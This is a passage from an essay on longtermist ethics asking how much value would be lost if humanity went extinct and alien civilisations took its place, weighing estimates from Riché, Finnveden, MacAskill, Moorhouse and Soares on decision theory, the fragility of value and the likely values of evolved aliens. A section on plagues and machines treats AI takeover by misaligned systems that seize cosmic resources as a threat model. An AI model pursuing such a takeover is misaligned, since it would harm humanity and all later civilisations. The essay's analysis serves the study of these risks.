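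In this example, the expected loss from extinction is 50 units whether or not we count copies. But counting them makes improving the future matter ten times as much, because improvements then count in all those crowded places too. Making humanity's future 1 per cent better is worth 0.55 units on the causal calculation and 5.5 on the evidential one. Riché's higher figures are therefore a reason to rank preventing extinction lower relative to improving the future, but not to think extinction would destroy less than we thought.

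A causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption also gets 91 per cent, because that assumption makes the crowded universe 100 times as probable. The low figures in Riché's table are for people who neither count copies nor accept self-indication.

The evidential estimate rises further if we count people who reason like us without being exact copies. A commenter on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of life. Self-indication favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes life on Earth twice as likely. But a total utilitarian who counts everyone who reasons in a similar way should give much more weight to the second. Riché likewise expects r to exceed 84 per cent once such people are counted.

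Riché suggests that anyone unsure which decision theory is right should act mainly on evidential decision theory, because our choices matter so much more if it is true. He admits that this is not fully rigorous. One uncomfortable consequence is that, given enough copies, even slight confidence in evidential decision theory would decide how we should act. If the universe is infinite, the number of copies may be too. Cook points out that adding up value over an infinite world could make all our options come out equally good.

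Ord replied to MacAskill that we are more likely than not to be alone in the affectable universe. This is a claim about probability, with no extra weight for worlds that contain more copies of us. His paper with Sandberg and Drexler supports it. The affectable universe has only about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, so we could easily be alone in it even if someone else lives in the part we can see. Even then, aliens just outside the region could expand into it and use what we left.

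If there is a 60 per cent chance that aliens will never arrive, they recover at most 40 per cent of our resources on average. But Ord's reply also depends on how we reason from our own existence. According to Cook, Ord and S. Jay Olson have shown that the self-indication assumption favours expanding civilisations in our future.

### Latecomers, and a second chance on Earth

In these estimates, a resource counts as recovered no matter how late somebody reaches it. Riché guesses that others might arrive anywhere from 0 to 40 billion years after we would have. Stars like the Sun last about ten billion years, though red dwarfs can last for trillions. Much of the starlight could therefore be gone, but the delay would matter much less if civilisations can run on free hydrogen or dark matter. Riché gives that a 50 per cent chance and allows for the possibility that Earth soon produces another civilisation.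 The average loss from decay is then about 6 per cent, which lowers the best guess for r from 84 to 79 per cent. Riché calls these figures speculative.

A civilisation that starts later can also reach less, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. Finnveden calculates that a civilisation starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent of the volume that we can. The loss is modest for shorter delays. Cook estimates that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light loses 0.0000019 per cent of its volume by waiting 100 years. At that rate, it would lose about 0.2 per cent by waiting ten million years and about 19 per cent by waiting a billion.

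Another intelligent species on Earth could therefore use most of the resources we would have used, even if there are no aliens and even on causal reasoning. None of the percentages in Riché's table includes this possibility. The Earth has perhaps one to two billion habitable years left, and Riché finds it plausible that evolution tends towards greater intelligence. If so, human extinction might do little more than delay the use of those resources.

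The hard-steps model gives a reason for doubt. If the step from clever animals to technological civilisation is easy, it would probably happen again soon. If it is hard, with an average wait of 100 billion years, say, the chance that it happens again within a billion years is about 1 per cent. For MacAskill's figure of 90 per cent to be right, with a billion years left, the average wait would have to be no more than about 430 million years. That it happened once tells us little about which is true, since we would not be here to ask if it hadn't. (Anyone who accepts self-indication will disagree, and will take our existence as evidence that the step is easy.)

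### Plagues and machines

The kind of catastrophe also affects r. Good aliens could make up for much of what a plague destroys, but they couldn't do the same after a takeover by machines that create nothing of value, because the machines would already occupy the region.

The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues on these grounds for putting more effort into preventing AI takeover than into preventing other causes of extinction. One reply estimates how much better preventing a takeover would be, using Finnveden's rounded figures of 70 per cent recovered and 30 per cent left empty. If aliens would do as well as humans and the AI's future would be worth nothing, extinction by plague loses 30 per cent of the future's value and a takeover loses all of it, so preventing the takeover is about three times as good.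 Under these assumptions the ratio is 1/(1 − r), where r is the share recovered. It exceeds six at Riché's best guess of 0.84 and is barely above one if r is 0.01. If aliens would do only half as well as humans, the factor of three falls to about one and a half.

Riché makes a similar comparison, assuming that humanity has an even chance of building AI that shares our goals and that other civilisations would restore 75 per cent of the expected value of ours. On these assumptions, keeping worthless AI systems from settling space does about four times as much good as the same effort spent on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Keeping those systems out of space would do no good if no other civilisation would replace ours.

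But not every AI catastrophe would close the region. In another reply to the post, a commenter doubts that we can be more than 90 per cent confident about any feature of a catastrophe caused by technology nobody has built yet. The disaster might not involve a single agent that wants resources, or the agent might trade with its neighbours or lose to them. Riché adds that destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and surviving afterwards, so the first AI systems capable of killing us might not outlast us. If only half of AI catastrophes closed the region, then with r at 0.7 the average one would lose 65 per cent of the future's value, and preventing it would still be about twice as good as preventing a plague.

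### Would aliens justify taking more risk?

Tabarrok argues that if valuable aliens would take our place, we should accept more risk in return for larger gains. Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Tabarrok thinks this makes sense in an otherwise empty universe, where extinction would lose much more value than human flourishing could add. If aliens would replace us, extinction would lose less, so AI and biotechnology, which might either destroy us or make life enormously better, become more attractive. Climate change becomes a relatively greater concern, because most of the harm it threatens falls short of extinction.

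Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and otherwise raises the value of the future from 100 to 105. If no one else would use the resources after our extinction, the expected value of using the technology is 94.5, so we should refuse it. If successors would create a future worth 90, the expected value is 103.5, so we should accept it. These figures leave out the people alive now. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and only someone who gives great weight to future lives could think the gain justifies those deaths.

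The result also depends on how the technology fails. If an AI takes over and keeps the aliens out, the expected value goes back to 94.5. Tabarrok groups AI with biotechnology, but the argument is much weaker for AI than for biotechnology.

A technology that wiped out humanity might also have wiped out the aliens. A 10 per cent risk of extinction could mean that the technology kills one in ten of the civilisations that develop it, which would leave plenty of others to use the resources. But it could also mean that there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills every civilisation that develops it. In that case, if it killed us, it would also kill any aliens who developed it and might otherwise have replaced us.

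Tabarrok relies partly on the work of Hanson and colleagues, which would make aliens likely even though we see none, but Cook's results make that work a less secure basis. The main example is the discovery of a civilisation on a nearby planet, from which Tabarrok infers that the galaxy probably has billions more. Such a discovery might actually lower r. If civilisations were that common and even a small fraction of them expanded, one should have settled the whole galaxy long ago. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another quiet civilisation to be active in our galaxy today only if fewer than about one in ten million ever expand. City lights on a nearby planet would therefore suggest that civilisations almost never expand. Our many neighbours would then be unlikely to use the resources we left behind, though we would probably never have used them either.

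## What it means for successors to share our values

The argument that like-minded successors make the loss small needs premise 4, that they would use the resources about as well as humans would have, so that q is close to 1. If they reached every star we left behind but did nothing worthwhile there, they would make up for none of the loss. People who expect successors to use the resources well often say that they might share our values. That phrase can mean at least four things, some of which hardly support the premise.

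### Four meanings

Successors might have the same terminal values as humans, meaning that they want the same things for their own sake. If we want suffering to end wherever it occurs, so do they, and a galaxy arranged to suit them would also suit us. We can call these shared aims. If successors also had the skill to achieve them, q would be close to 1 without any further assumption about their values.

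They might instead have self-referring values like ours, such as "my kind should flourish", which favor different things depending on who holds them. Two fathers who each want "my child" to win the same race could state their wish in the same words, but only one of them can get it. If humans and aliens each wanted their own kind to fill the galaxy, this similarity in their values would make them rivals. Such values are common among humans. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that many past moralities put the dominance of one's own religion, nation or empire above everything else.

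A third possibility is that successors have our capacity for moral reflection. They can question what they want, listen to arguments and change their minds. This would lead them to our values only if reflection converges on the same values from different starting points, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it does even among humans. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection instead works like a random walk, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for four times as long end up twice as far apart on average.

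Much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied these, someone who thinks only experiences matter will want a very different world from someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want. Aliens' values would start further from ours than human values are from each other. This gap would not matter if there were a moral truth that any careful thinker would find and act on, but that is a large extra assumption.

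Finally, successors' values might partly overlap with ours. They might lack some of our values, have others that we lack, or weigh the same ones differently. Some kinds of overlap would help the people alive today without preserving much of the future's value. A commenter on AI researcher Nate Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* accepts that an AI would not automatically care broadly about others, but disputes that it would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. Both points could be true, since an AI might keep us alive, as we do giant pandas, and still have a q close to 0.

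### Four alien civilisations

"Our values" can mean the values humans would endorse at their best or the values they act on, and successors with the first kind would be much better than successors with the second. If the aliens in the plague case care about all minds, as the best humans do, they might well do better than humanity, because most humans fall short of that standard. Humans keep tens of billions of farmed animals in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. If our descendants kept such habits and produced 0.6 units of value where the aliens would produce 0.9 from the same resources, q would be 1.5.

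Suppose the aliens love only their own kind, as many humans do. An impartial judge still counts their happiness, so if they settle empty planets and harm nobody, q could be close to 1. The outcome is much worse if other creatures are in their power. Say each alien citizen has a life worth 1 unit and keeps two thinking servants whose lives are worth −0.4 each. The total is 0.2, and with a third servant it falls to −0.2. If humans would have produced 1 unit from the same resources, q equals the total in each case.

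Someone whose values are self-referring will judge these aliens differently. If only human flourishing matters to that person, aliens who love their kind exactly as we love ours contribute nothing of value, and q is 0 however well they live.

Members of the third civilisation pursue our goals, composing symphonies, proving theorems and raising their young, but they have no experiences. On hedonism, the view that well-being consists of good and bad experiences, their own lives are worth nothing. On preference-satisfaction views, well-being consists of getting what one wants, so their lives might go very well if the wants of unfeeling beings count. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, though it is unclear whether a being that feels nothing can have a friend. Soares finds it plausible that humanity, after reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of such creatures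 to an empty one, but he isn't sure.

If these aliens had all of our aims, the galaxy would still contain beings who can feel. Many of us want there to be happy lives, whoever lives them, and aliens who wanted that would create beings who could be happy, as Greaves's unfeeling machines do. The danger is aliens who share our everyday goals, such as art, science and raising children, but do not care whether anyone enjoys the results.

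The last civilisation lacks just one human value. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of boredom, which makes humans want a steady supply of new things to learn and do. Aliens without that desire might find the most exciting possible moment and relive it over and over on every planet they settled. We might think the moment wonderful if it happened once, but Yudkowsky thinks a universe containing nothing else would lack almost everything of value.

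One objection is that any intelligent species needs something like boredom, because a creature that keeps repeating itself will never invent spaceships. Yudkowsky answers that it needs to explore only while exploring pays. A mind that wanted nothing but paperclips would search for better ways of making them until further searching was no longer worth the cost, and would then use the best method for ever. Humans go on seeking novelty after it has stopped being useful. (Some humans, anyway. Plenty of people are happy to play the same game thousands of times, so it is not obvious how much novelty "our values" require.)

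Even if such aliens are possible, how bad their civilisation would be is debatable. To a hedonist, a blissful moment is worth as much the millionth time as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value simply adds up across space and time, there is probably one best way to arrange a given quantity of matter, and an ideal civilisation would copy it as often as possible. By that standard, the aliens without boredom might come close to the ideal, and humans would waste most of the universe on variety.

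### What a small difference costs

Yudkowsky's broader claim, the fragility of value, is that human values have many parts and that losing just one could destroy most of the future's value. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three he would least like to lose. He adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just a few such traits.

Whether a small difference in values would cause a large loss depends on how the dimensions of value combine. Suppose value has five equally important dimensions, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, and we score successors on each, with 1 as the human level. Then q is the average of the five scores if the dimensions add up, and the product if they multiply.

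| Successors' scores | q if dimensions add up | q if dimensions multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 on four, 0 on the other | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 on all five | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 on two, 0.8 on three | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1.1 on all five | 1.1 | 1.61 |

If r is 0.9 and successors score 0.8 on every dimension, 28 per cent of the value is lost when the dimensions are added and about 71 per cent when they are multiplied. Multiplication also magnifies small advantages, so successors who are 10 per cent better than us on every dimension produce 61 per cent more value.

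Multiplication seems right for some combinations. For example, nobody can enjoy music if nobody is conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of people whose lives go well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. Their overall well-being may be closer to that of an average life than the best lives. But a life without music or a civilisation without jokes isn't worthless. Probably a few things are indispensable and the rest can partly make up for one another.

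Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* uses a simple model to show how much this matters. The model gives each future a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, then multiplies the scores to get the future's value. The average score is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. With six dimensions, a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of about 0.02, because one score is very low.

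The scores in this model are independent. If a civilisation instead got the same random score on all five dimensions, the average value would be about 0.17, more than five times as high. A civilisation that is good at noticing its mistakes might do well on many dimensions together, which is a reason to care whether successors can reflect, even if reflection would not lead them to our exact values.

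But humanity has to get these things right too. If humans and aliens each draw five independent random scores, their expected values are equal, although half the time one does more than seven times as well as the other. So the fragility of value is a reason to expect aliens to do worse than us only if humans are more likely to score well, for instance because the scores measure how closely a future matches what humans would want after reflection.

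### How far most futures fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures in which humanity survives would fall far short of the best. Their benchmark is a future better than 99.99 per cent of those we might get, and they call a future a eutopia if it is at least 90 per cent as good as this benchmark. They define value using gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is as good as getting the second for certain.

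Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. They think it is a mistake to prefer the certainty of this to a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Most of us would prefer the certainty, and they admit in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, that they share this intuition.

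One of their reasons is that even a happy society could easily make a disastrous moral mistake without anyone noticing. It could give digital minds too few rights or too many, create too few people, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. Most of these choices have no safe option. For example, a small population of very happy people loses nearly all the possible value if total well-being is what counts, but on some rival views a huge population of less happy people may lose nearly all of it.

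They also argue that nearly every plausible way of measuring value is "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, since we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. To come close to the best future, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way, because some uses probably produce far more value than others.

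We might avoid this by putting a ceiling on value. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe hardly helps. The universe is so large that anything we add makes a tiny difference, and over such a small range value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the ceiling instead applies to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough that one happy solar system gets at least halfway to it, the result depends on how we count bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to apply the ceiling to good things and a matching floor to bad things, then add the results. But then one star system of misery among 10²² good ones would remove at least half of the achievable value, because misery on that scale is already halfway to the floor.

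If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a eutopia is much easier to reach. Oddly, even a universe with millions of galaxies of misery could then be a eutopia. If happiness elsewhere exactly balanced the misery, adding a single happy solar system would be enough.

Critics discussing the summary find some of these arguments unconvincing. One doubts that we should count good and bad things separately, because it is unclear whether the units should be moments, lives or galaxies. The same critic proposes multiplying average well-being by a function of population that rises ever more slowly. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the value of a universe that already had countless others. MacAskill agrees that this avoids the odd consequence, but objects that it would probably imply that near-term extinction is very good.

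Another critic points out that if the future's value is the product of a great many factors, any improvement we make will still leave the future a tiny fraction as good as it could be. Most of the value at stake is then in worlds where civilisations reliably get things right. MacAskill replies that this is true for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five.

Suppose there is an even chance that the world is forgiving, so that humans would achieve the best possible future, worth 1, and an even chance that it is unforgiving, so that they would achieve only 0.001. If aliens would use all the resources and do as well as us in the forgiving world but only a tenth as well in the unforgiving one, replacement loses less than 0.1 per cent of the expected value. If they would do only a tenth as well in both, it loses 90 per cent. How aliens would do in worlds where we would fail anyway hardly affects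 the result, so the main question is whether the things that would make humanity succeed, such as wealth, better reasoning and the ability to strike bargains, would also make aliens succeed.

MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, its future will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Successors could therefore fall far short of the best future and still match ours. If humanity would have achieved 7 per cent, aliens need only achieve 7 per cent for q to be 1, and they could do so in ways that have little in common with ours. On a view that isn't fussy, q would also be close to 1, because humans and decent aliens would both come close to the best feasible future.

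In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth 0.001 per cent of the best as barren, since its joy and discovery would be real and could dwarf everything humanity has enjoyed so far. Another participant asks why we should aim for a narrow target we will probably miss instead of making steady improvements. Moorhouse answers that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb, and hopes that the two approaches lead to similar actions in practice.

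### Whose standard?

Impartiality does not determine what is in anyone's interest or how much variety is worth. Two impartial judges could therefore disagree completely about the aliens who never feel bored, and they would need some further standard to decide between their views.

MacAskill often writes as if there were a correct moral view, but says that readers who doubt this can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This substitution makes a large difference when comparing humans with aliens. If there is a correct view, neither species is closer to it merely because of who they are, but if the standard is what humans would prefer after ideal reflection, humans start closer to it than aliens do.

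Soares defends judging values by human standards. He argues that no system of values is built into the universe, and that even if one were, that would give us no reason to adopt it. When we call our present values flawed, we judge them by other values we hold. One of these is cosmopolitan concern, which extends to all sentient beings but which non-human minds may not share.

Soares imagines humans meeting a species of ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses. The ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species living in their territory. A cosmopolitan human cares about both species, even if neither cares about us, and would bargain with the ant-people to protect the Fuzzies. But they would not care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with those who don't care about them at all. Cosmopolitanism, as Soares understands it, is therefore not neutral between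 value systems.

We should therefore care who gets each galaxy. Soares expects most of the value in a universe shared with the ant-people to come from the humans and from the meeting of the two cultures. If humans had three times as many stars as the ant-people, he would not give away a third of them to make the shares equal, even though he thinks humanity values fairness a great deal.

A critic might see this as disguised partiality, since alien philosophers could use the same argument to defend an alien standard. Suppose that by human standards a galaxy is worth 10 units if humans control it and 1 if aliens do, and that by alien standards the figures are reversed. Neither side gives extra weight to its own members' interests, yet each wants the galaxy for itself, just as two species with self-referring values would.

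Soares can answer that where a value comes from is different from what it is about. Someone may oppose slavery because of their upbringing, but their concern is for the slaves. We can tell the two apart by asking what people would want if aliens were better at promoting what those people value. Someone who wants humans to flourish because they are humans would still want humans to have the galaxy, but a true cosmopolitan would want the aliens to have it.

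Soares mostly passes this test. He hopes our descendants will have values that astonish him, and he would be glad for humanity to meet aliens even though humans would then control fewer stars. But he thinks a good outcome would probably give a fair share to the kinds of fun that began with humans. That part of his standard is self-referring, since an alien version would reserve a share for alien fun.

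The economist Robin Hanson has a related complaint about people who worry that AI will have the wrong values. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Hanson accuses them of treating AIs as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the complaint implausible but thinks it has some merit, and that the fragility of value makes it more troubling. If small differences in values can destroy most of what matters, we have reason to fear our great-grandchildren's values as well as those of aliens and machines.

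Even people who want a good long-term future disagree about how much change we should accept. Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that a great future would have to be radically different from anything we know. Successors who reflected carefully and treated everyone well, but cared about things that mean nothing to us, could have a q near 0 on the first view and well above 1 on the second.

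## Whether evolved aliens would share our values

The plague thought experiment assumes that the aliens love their children and treat one another fairly, but real aliens would have whatever values their evolution and history gave them. Those values would affect q, the value that successors create per unit of resources relative to humans. It could be close to 1 if evolution produces much the same values wherever it produces intelligence, but it could be almost anything if our values depend on accidents of human history.

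### What evolution would probably repeat

Anything complicated enough for us to recognise as an alien almost certainly evolved by natural selection or was built by something that did. Selection needs only heredity, variation, and some variants leaving more offspring than others, so general theories about which behaviour it favours should hold even for life without DNA or on planets unlike ours.

Care for relatives is the value we can most safely predict in evolved aliens. *Evolution of Cooperation* describes Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative when their relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain. Human siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a brother if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. The rule isn't specific to Earth, but relatedness depends on how a species reproduces. Clones have a relatedness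 of 1, so selection favours any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses. Aliens who reproduced by cloning might be more selfless towards their own line than any human has been, and have little reason to care about anyone outside it.

Selection can also favour helping a non-relative who later returns the favour. This kind of cooperation may help explain how intelligence evolves. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) modelled simple artificial brains facing problems like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by cheating. Selection for good decisions favoured greater intelligence, and clever strategies then selected for still cleverer ones. So a very intelligent species probably has a long history of cooperation, though it may have practised deceit just as much.

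Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that evolution builds minds by reusing existing abilities, so habits for finding food get reused for finding mates and then ideas. In one experiment they cite, people fished in a series of simulated ponds, and leaving a pond after too long without a catch was close to the best possible rule. People asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes do something similar, listing big cats and then moving on to pets. Food and shelter come in patches on any world with life, so Todd and Miller expect aliens to search similarly. They also expect aliens to show off their intelligence to potential mates, and to feel disgust, because every large organism has parasites.

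Yudkowsky imagines aliens who feel no boredom and relive one perfect moment forever. In foraging theory, an animal should leave a patch when it could do better elsewhere. A pleasure that never fades gives it no reason to leave, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But evolved minds keep quirks from their earlier tasks. People searching their memories tend to stay near the last thing they thought of, as if jumping to a distant idea took energy, like walking to a distant pond. Aliens might likewise stay restless long after restlessness stopped being useful, which would make them more like us than Yudkowsky fears.

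Even so, aliens might feel no goodwill towards outsiders. Todd and Miller point out that they would not be related to us and so would have no genetic reason to care about our welfare. But if a plague had already killed all humans, there would be none left for them to mistreat. The value of their future would then depend on how they treated one another and any other creatures in their power. Caring for their kin and dealing fairly with each other might be enough to give most of them good lives.

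How aliens would treat other creatures is a bigger worry. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose ancestors competed with a rival intelligent species instead of with bands of their own kind. Its members might automatically hate all other intelligent species and consider peace with them insane. Such aliens could be devoted parents and honest neighbours, but if they settled a galaxy with other thinking species, or built thinking machines to serve them, q could easily be negative.

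Todd and Miller restrict their predictions to minds that have not yet redesigned themselves or built artificial minds. A civilisation that reached our part of space would probably have done both long before. We can therefore use evolution to predict, at best, the values the aliens started with.

### The routes into space

Riché thinks we can say more, because few kinds of creature would get as far as settling space. He discusses the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis of *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, on which q is close to 1. To judge it, he argues, we need to know about "shapers", the individuals who most influence what their civilisations do in space, rather than about aliens in general. He would give more weight to shapers whose descendants take more resources. On Earth, the shapers might be the ten people with most influence over AI if its development is centralised,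 or the top ten thousand if it isn't.

Riché describes a series of races in which the winners take nearly everything. The first is between kinds of chemistry. Estimates of how readily life leads to civilisation range over dozens of orders of magnitude, so two chemistries are unlikely to produce civilisations at nearly the same rate. If life based on carbon and water produces a thousand civilisations for every one that a rival chemistry produces, it will account for 99.9 per cent of the civilisations from the two. The next race is between planets. A small planet loses its air and cools too fast to keep its continents moving, while a very large one may have an atmosphere too thick for light to get through. In the race between species that follows, Riché expects social, land-living hunters with large brains to win. Regions, countries and companies compete next, and finally individuals compete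 to influence the first superintelligent AI.

Other pressures might make the winners' values more alike. Every economy has to deal with scarcity, free riders, and agents who cheat those they work for, and norms of honesty and fair punishment help with all of these. Civilisations that are bad at cooperating may also destroy themselves before they spread into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue that our own descendants would probably have to be well coordinated to survive long enough to settle space.

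The early races, which concern things like carbon chemistry, are the most convincing but have the least to do with values. The later races select for ability and ambition, and Riché describes the likely winners as clever, wealthy people who want influence and work well in teams. On Earth, people like that disagree about whether animals matter and whether it would be good to create vast numbers of digital minds, and much of the future's value could depend on such questions. The later races are also modelled on Earth's history, so using them to predict that aliens will resemble us is partly circular. Riché claims only that aliens' values vary less than people tend to assume, not that they would be the same as ours.

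Riché argues mainly from our ignorance. By the principle of mediocrity, if we know nothing that distinguishes humanity from other civilisations, we should expect it to be typical. We do know something about humans, but Riché thinks we understand very little about how a species' character affects its distant future. He therefore thinks we would need to find something very unusual about ourselves before expecting our future to be much better or worse than that of other civilisations.

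This argument points in the right direction, but weak evidence can matter more than it implies. Suppose civilisations produce an average of 1 unit of value from given resources, humans are one standard deviation kinder than the average species, and a species' kindness now has a correlation of only 0.1 with the value it eventually produces. On a simple linear model, humanity's expected value is then a tenth of a standard deviation (in value) above the average. If that standard deviation is 1, humanity's expected value is 1.1, and q is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. But if a few outstanding civilisations produce most of the value, the standard deviation might be 10, which would make humanity's expected value 2 and q 1/2. The more unequal civilisations are, the less evidence it takes to make humanity worth keeping on impartial grounds, or worth replacing if the evidence goes the other way.

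### How humans came to care about strangers

Soares thinks humans are unusual. He expects evolved aliens to care about at least some things that we would vaguely recognise, but doubts that many things are common to nearly all space-faring species. He thinks humans care so broadly because our ancestors' success depended on people outside the family, they weren't clever enough to calculate the exact advantage of each kind act, and things then changed too fast for natural selection to reduce the excess kindness.

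Hunters who calculated perfectly would share meat only when they expected a return, but those with cruder minds grow fond of the people they hunt with, which works nearly as well in a small band. When their descendants live in cities and read about foreign famines, the same fondness can extend to people who will never repay them. If selection had continued for another few million years, those descendants might have ended up caring about others only when it paid off.

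Soares doesn't know how often this mixture occurs, but there is some reason to think it is common. A species whose members build up technology by learning from one another has to be social. Todd and Miller argue that evolution everywhere settles for rough rules of thumb, because the drawbacks of better ones would outweigh the benefits, so the relevant kind of stupidity may be nearly universal. As for speed, Riché expects intelligent species to reach space or die out within a time that is short by the standards of genetic evolution.

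But the mixture makes wide concern possible without guaranteeing it. Barkow's xenophobes could be social, limited in intellect and fast to develop, and still be kind only to their own species. Humans have been very tender towards their neighbours while being indifferent to slaves. It seems likely that many aliens would be good to each other, but it is quite uncertain how many would be good to anyone else.

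### Whether anyone would be conscious

Soares also doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious, because he suspects that consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolutionary history. If his thinking contains no huge mistakes, he puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced alien species are conscious. He gives a one-in-four chance that it does contain a huge mistake. If we assume even odds in that case, the overall chance that many are conscious is between 31 and 38 per cent.

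He describes a time machine to show that a powerful problem-solver could be unconscious. The machine performs random actions and resets the universe whenever a chosen result doesn't follow. If it were set to produce paperclips, it would keep resetting until there were factories and whatever defences they needed. It would look like a brilliant planner from the outside, even though it does no thinking.

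His other argument is that an alien's behaviour wouldn't prove that it feels pain. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently saying "I sneezed" to oneself after each sneeze. If we saw a dog sneeze, we couldn't conclude that it had said this to itself, because we can explain the sneeze without assuming that it did. In the same way, an alien might pull its hand from a fire for the reasons we do and yet lack whatever further process makes our pain felt.

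These arguments show that unconscious intelligence is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Nobody can build the time machine, and evolved problem-solvers have to be made of something like nerve cells and run on a limited supply of energy. Perhaps the most energy-efficient way to do that always involves feeling. Riché expects pleasure and suffering to evolve widely because they push animals towards food and away from injury. Soares could reply that a signal can push an animal without being felt. Whether he is right depends on what consciousness does, which nobody knows.

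Whether the aliens are conscious could matter more for q than how kind they are. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the aliens who replace us are conscious, that conscious aliens do as well as humans, and that unconscious ones produce nothing of value. The average q is then one third. This is too low for anyone who, like Soares, might value a civilisation of unfeeling creatures. It is about right for a hedonist who accepts Soares's one-in-three odds, unless the unfeeling aliens create other beings who are happy.

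### How Soares ranks the successors

Soares compares futures by asking what would happen if a species got what it would want after knowing more, thinking faster and growing wiser together. Yudkowsky calls these wishes the species' coherent extrapolated volition. Soares ranks a future that fulfils humanity's extrapolated wishes first, one where humans never build superintelligence second, one where a random alien species fulfils its own extrapolated wishes third, and one with a misaligned AI last. He guesses that the value drops by a large factor at each step, even excluding aliens who are sadistic or would fill space with some pointless object. He stresses that his figures are rough, unstable guesses and not the output of a model.

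He still expects the average alien future to be much better than an empty universe. But he suspects it would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans without superintelligence, which would put q at 0.01 or below. He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because similar processes shaped their values and ours.

Aliens who share many of our concerns can deliberately produce what we hate as well as what we love. A cruel alien who understands suffering could create far more of it than one who does not. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, though he thinks sadistic ones are rare. He guesses that the most common aliens are unconscious but lead recognisable lives, and that the next most common are unconscious and fill space with something worthless.

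The ranking assumes that each species gets what it would want on reflection, so it does not measure how much we should expect to lose if aliens replaced humanity now. Soares doubts that humanity will manage this, since it first has to build superintelligent AI that does what people intend. He guesses that a third of advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Suppose that a successful human future is worth 100, a successful alien one 10, and any failure nothing. With a two-thirds chance of success, the aliens' future is worth 6.7 in expectation. If humanity's chance is one half, its future is worth 50 and q is 0.13. If humanity's chance is only 5 per cent, its future is worth 5 and q is 1.33. A person could therefore agree with Soares that human values are far better than alien ones and still conclude that aliens would probably do more good with the same resources.

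### Preferring our own descendants

Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that we can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate than humans. They still prefer human settlement, because they suspect that what we would want after reflection depends partly on our being human.

They illustrate this with two people, Ana and Chris. Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad and expects alien settlement to be even worse, so the prospect of aliens gives her a reason to want humanity to survive, like the pessimist in Tomasik's example. Chris values human settlement at 1 and expects aliens to do less well, but doesn't know whether their future would be good or bad. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens come if we don't settle. For Chris, the value of preventing extinction then falls to 0.75 if the aliens' future is worth 0.5, and rises to 1.25 if it is worth −0.5. Since the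 prospect of aliens could move his estimate either way, it should change his view less than Ana's.

The example is less certain to hold for Ana than for Chris. If Ana is a pessimist because she fears suffering, a civilisation less like ours might suit her better. Soares's unconscious aliens would not suffer, and if they had no interest in creating minds that could suffer, she might well prefer them to her own descendants.

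### Moral truth and reflection

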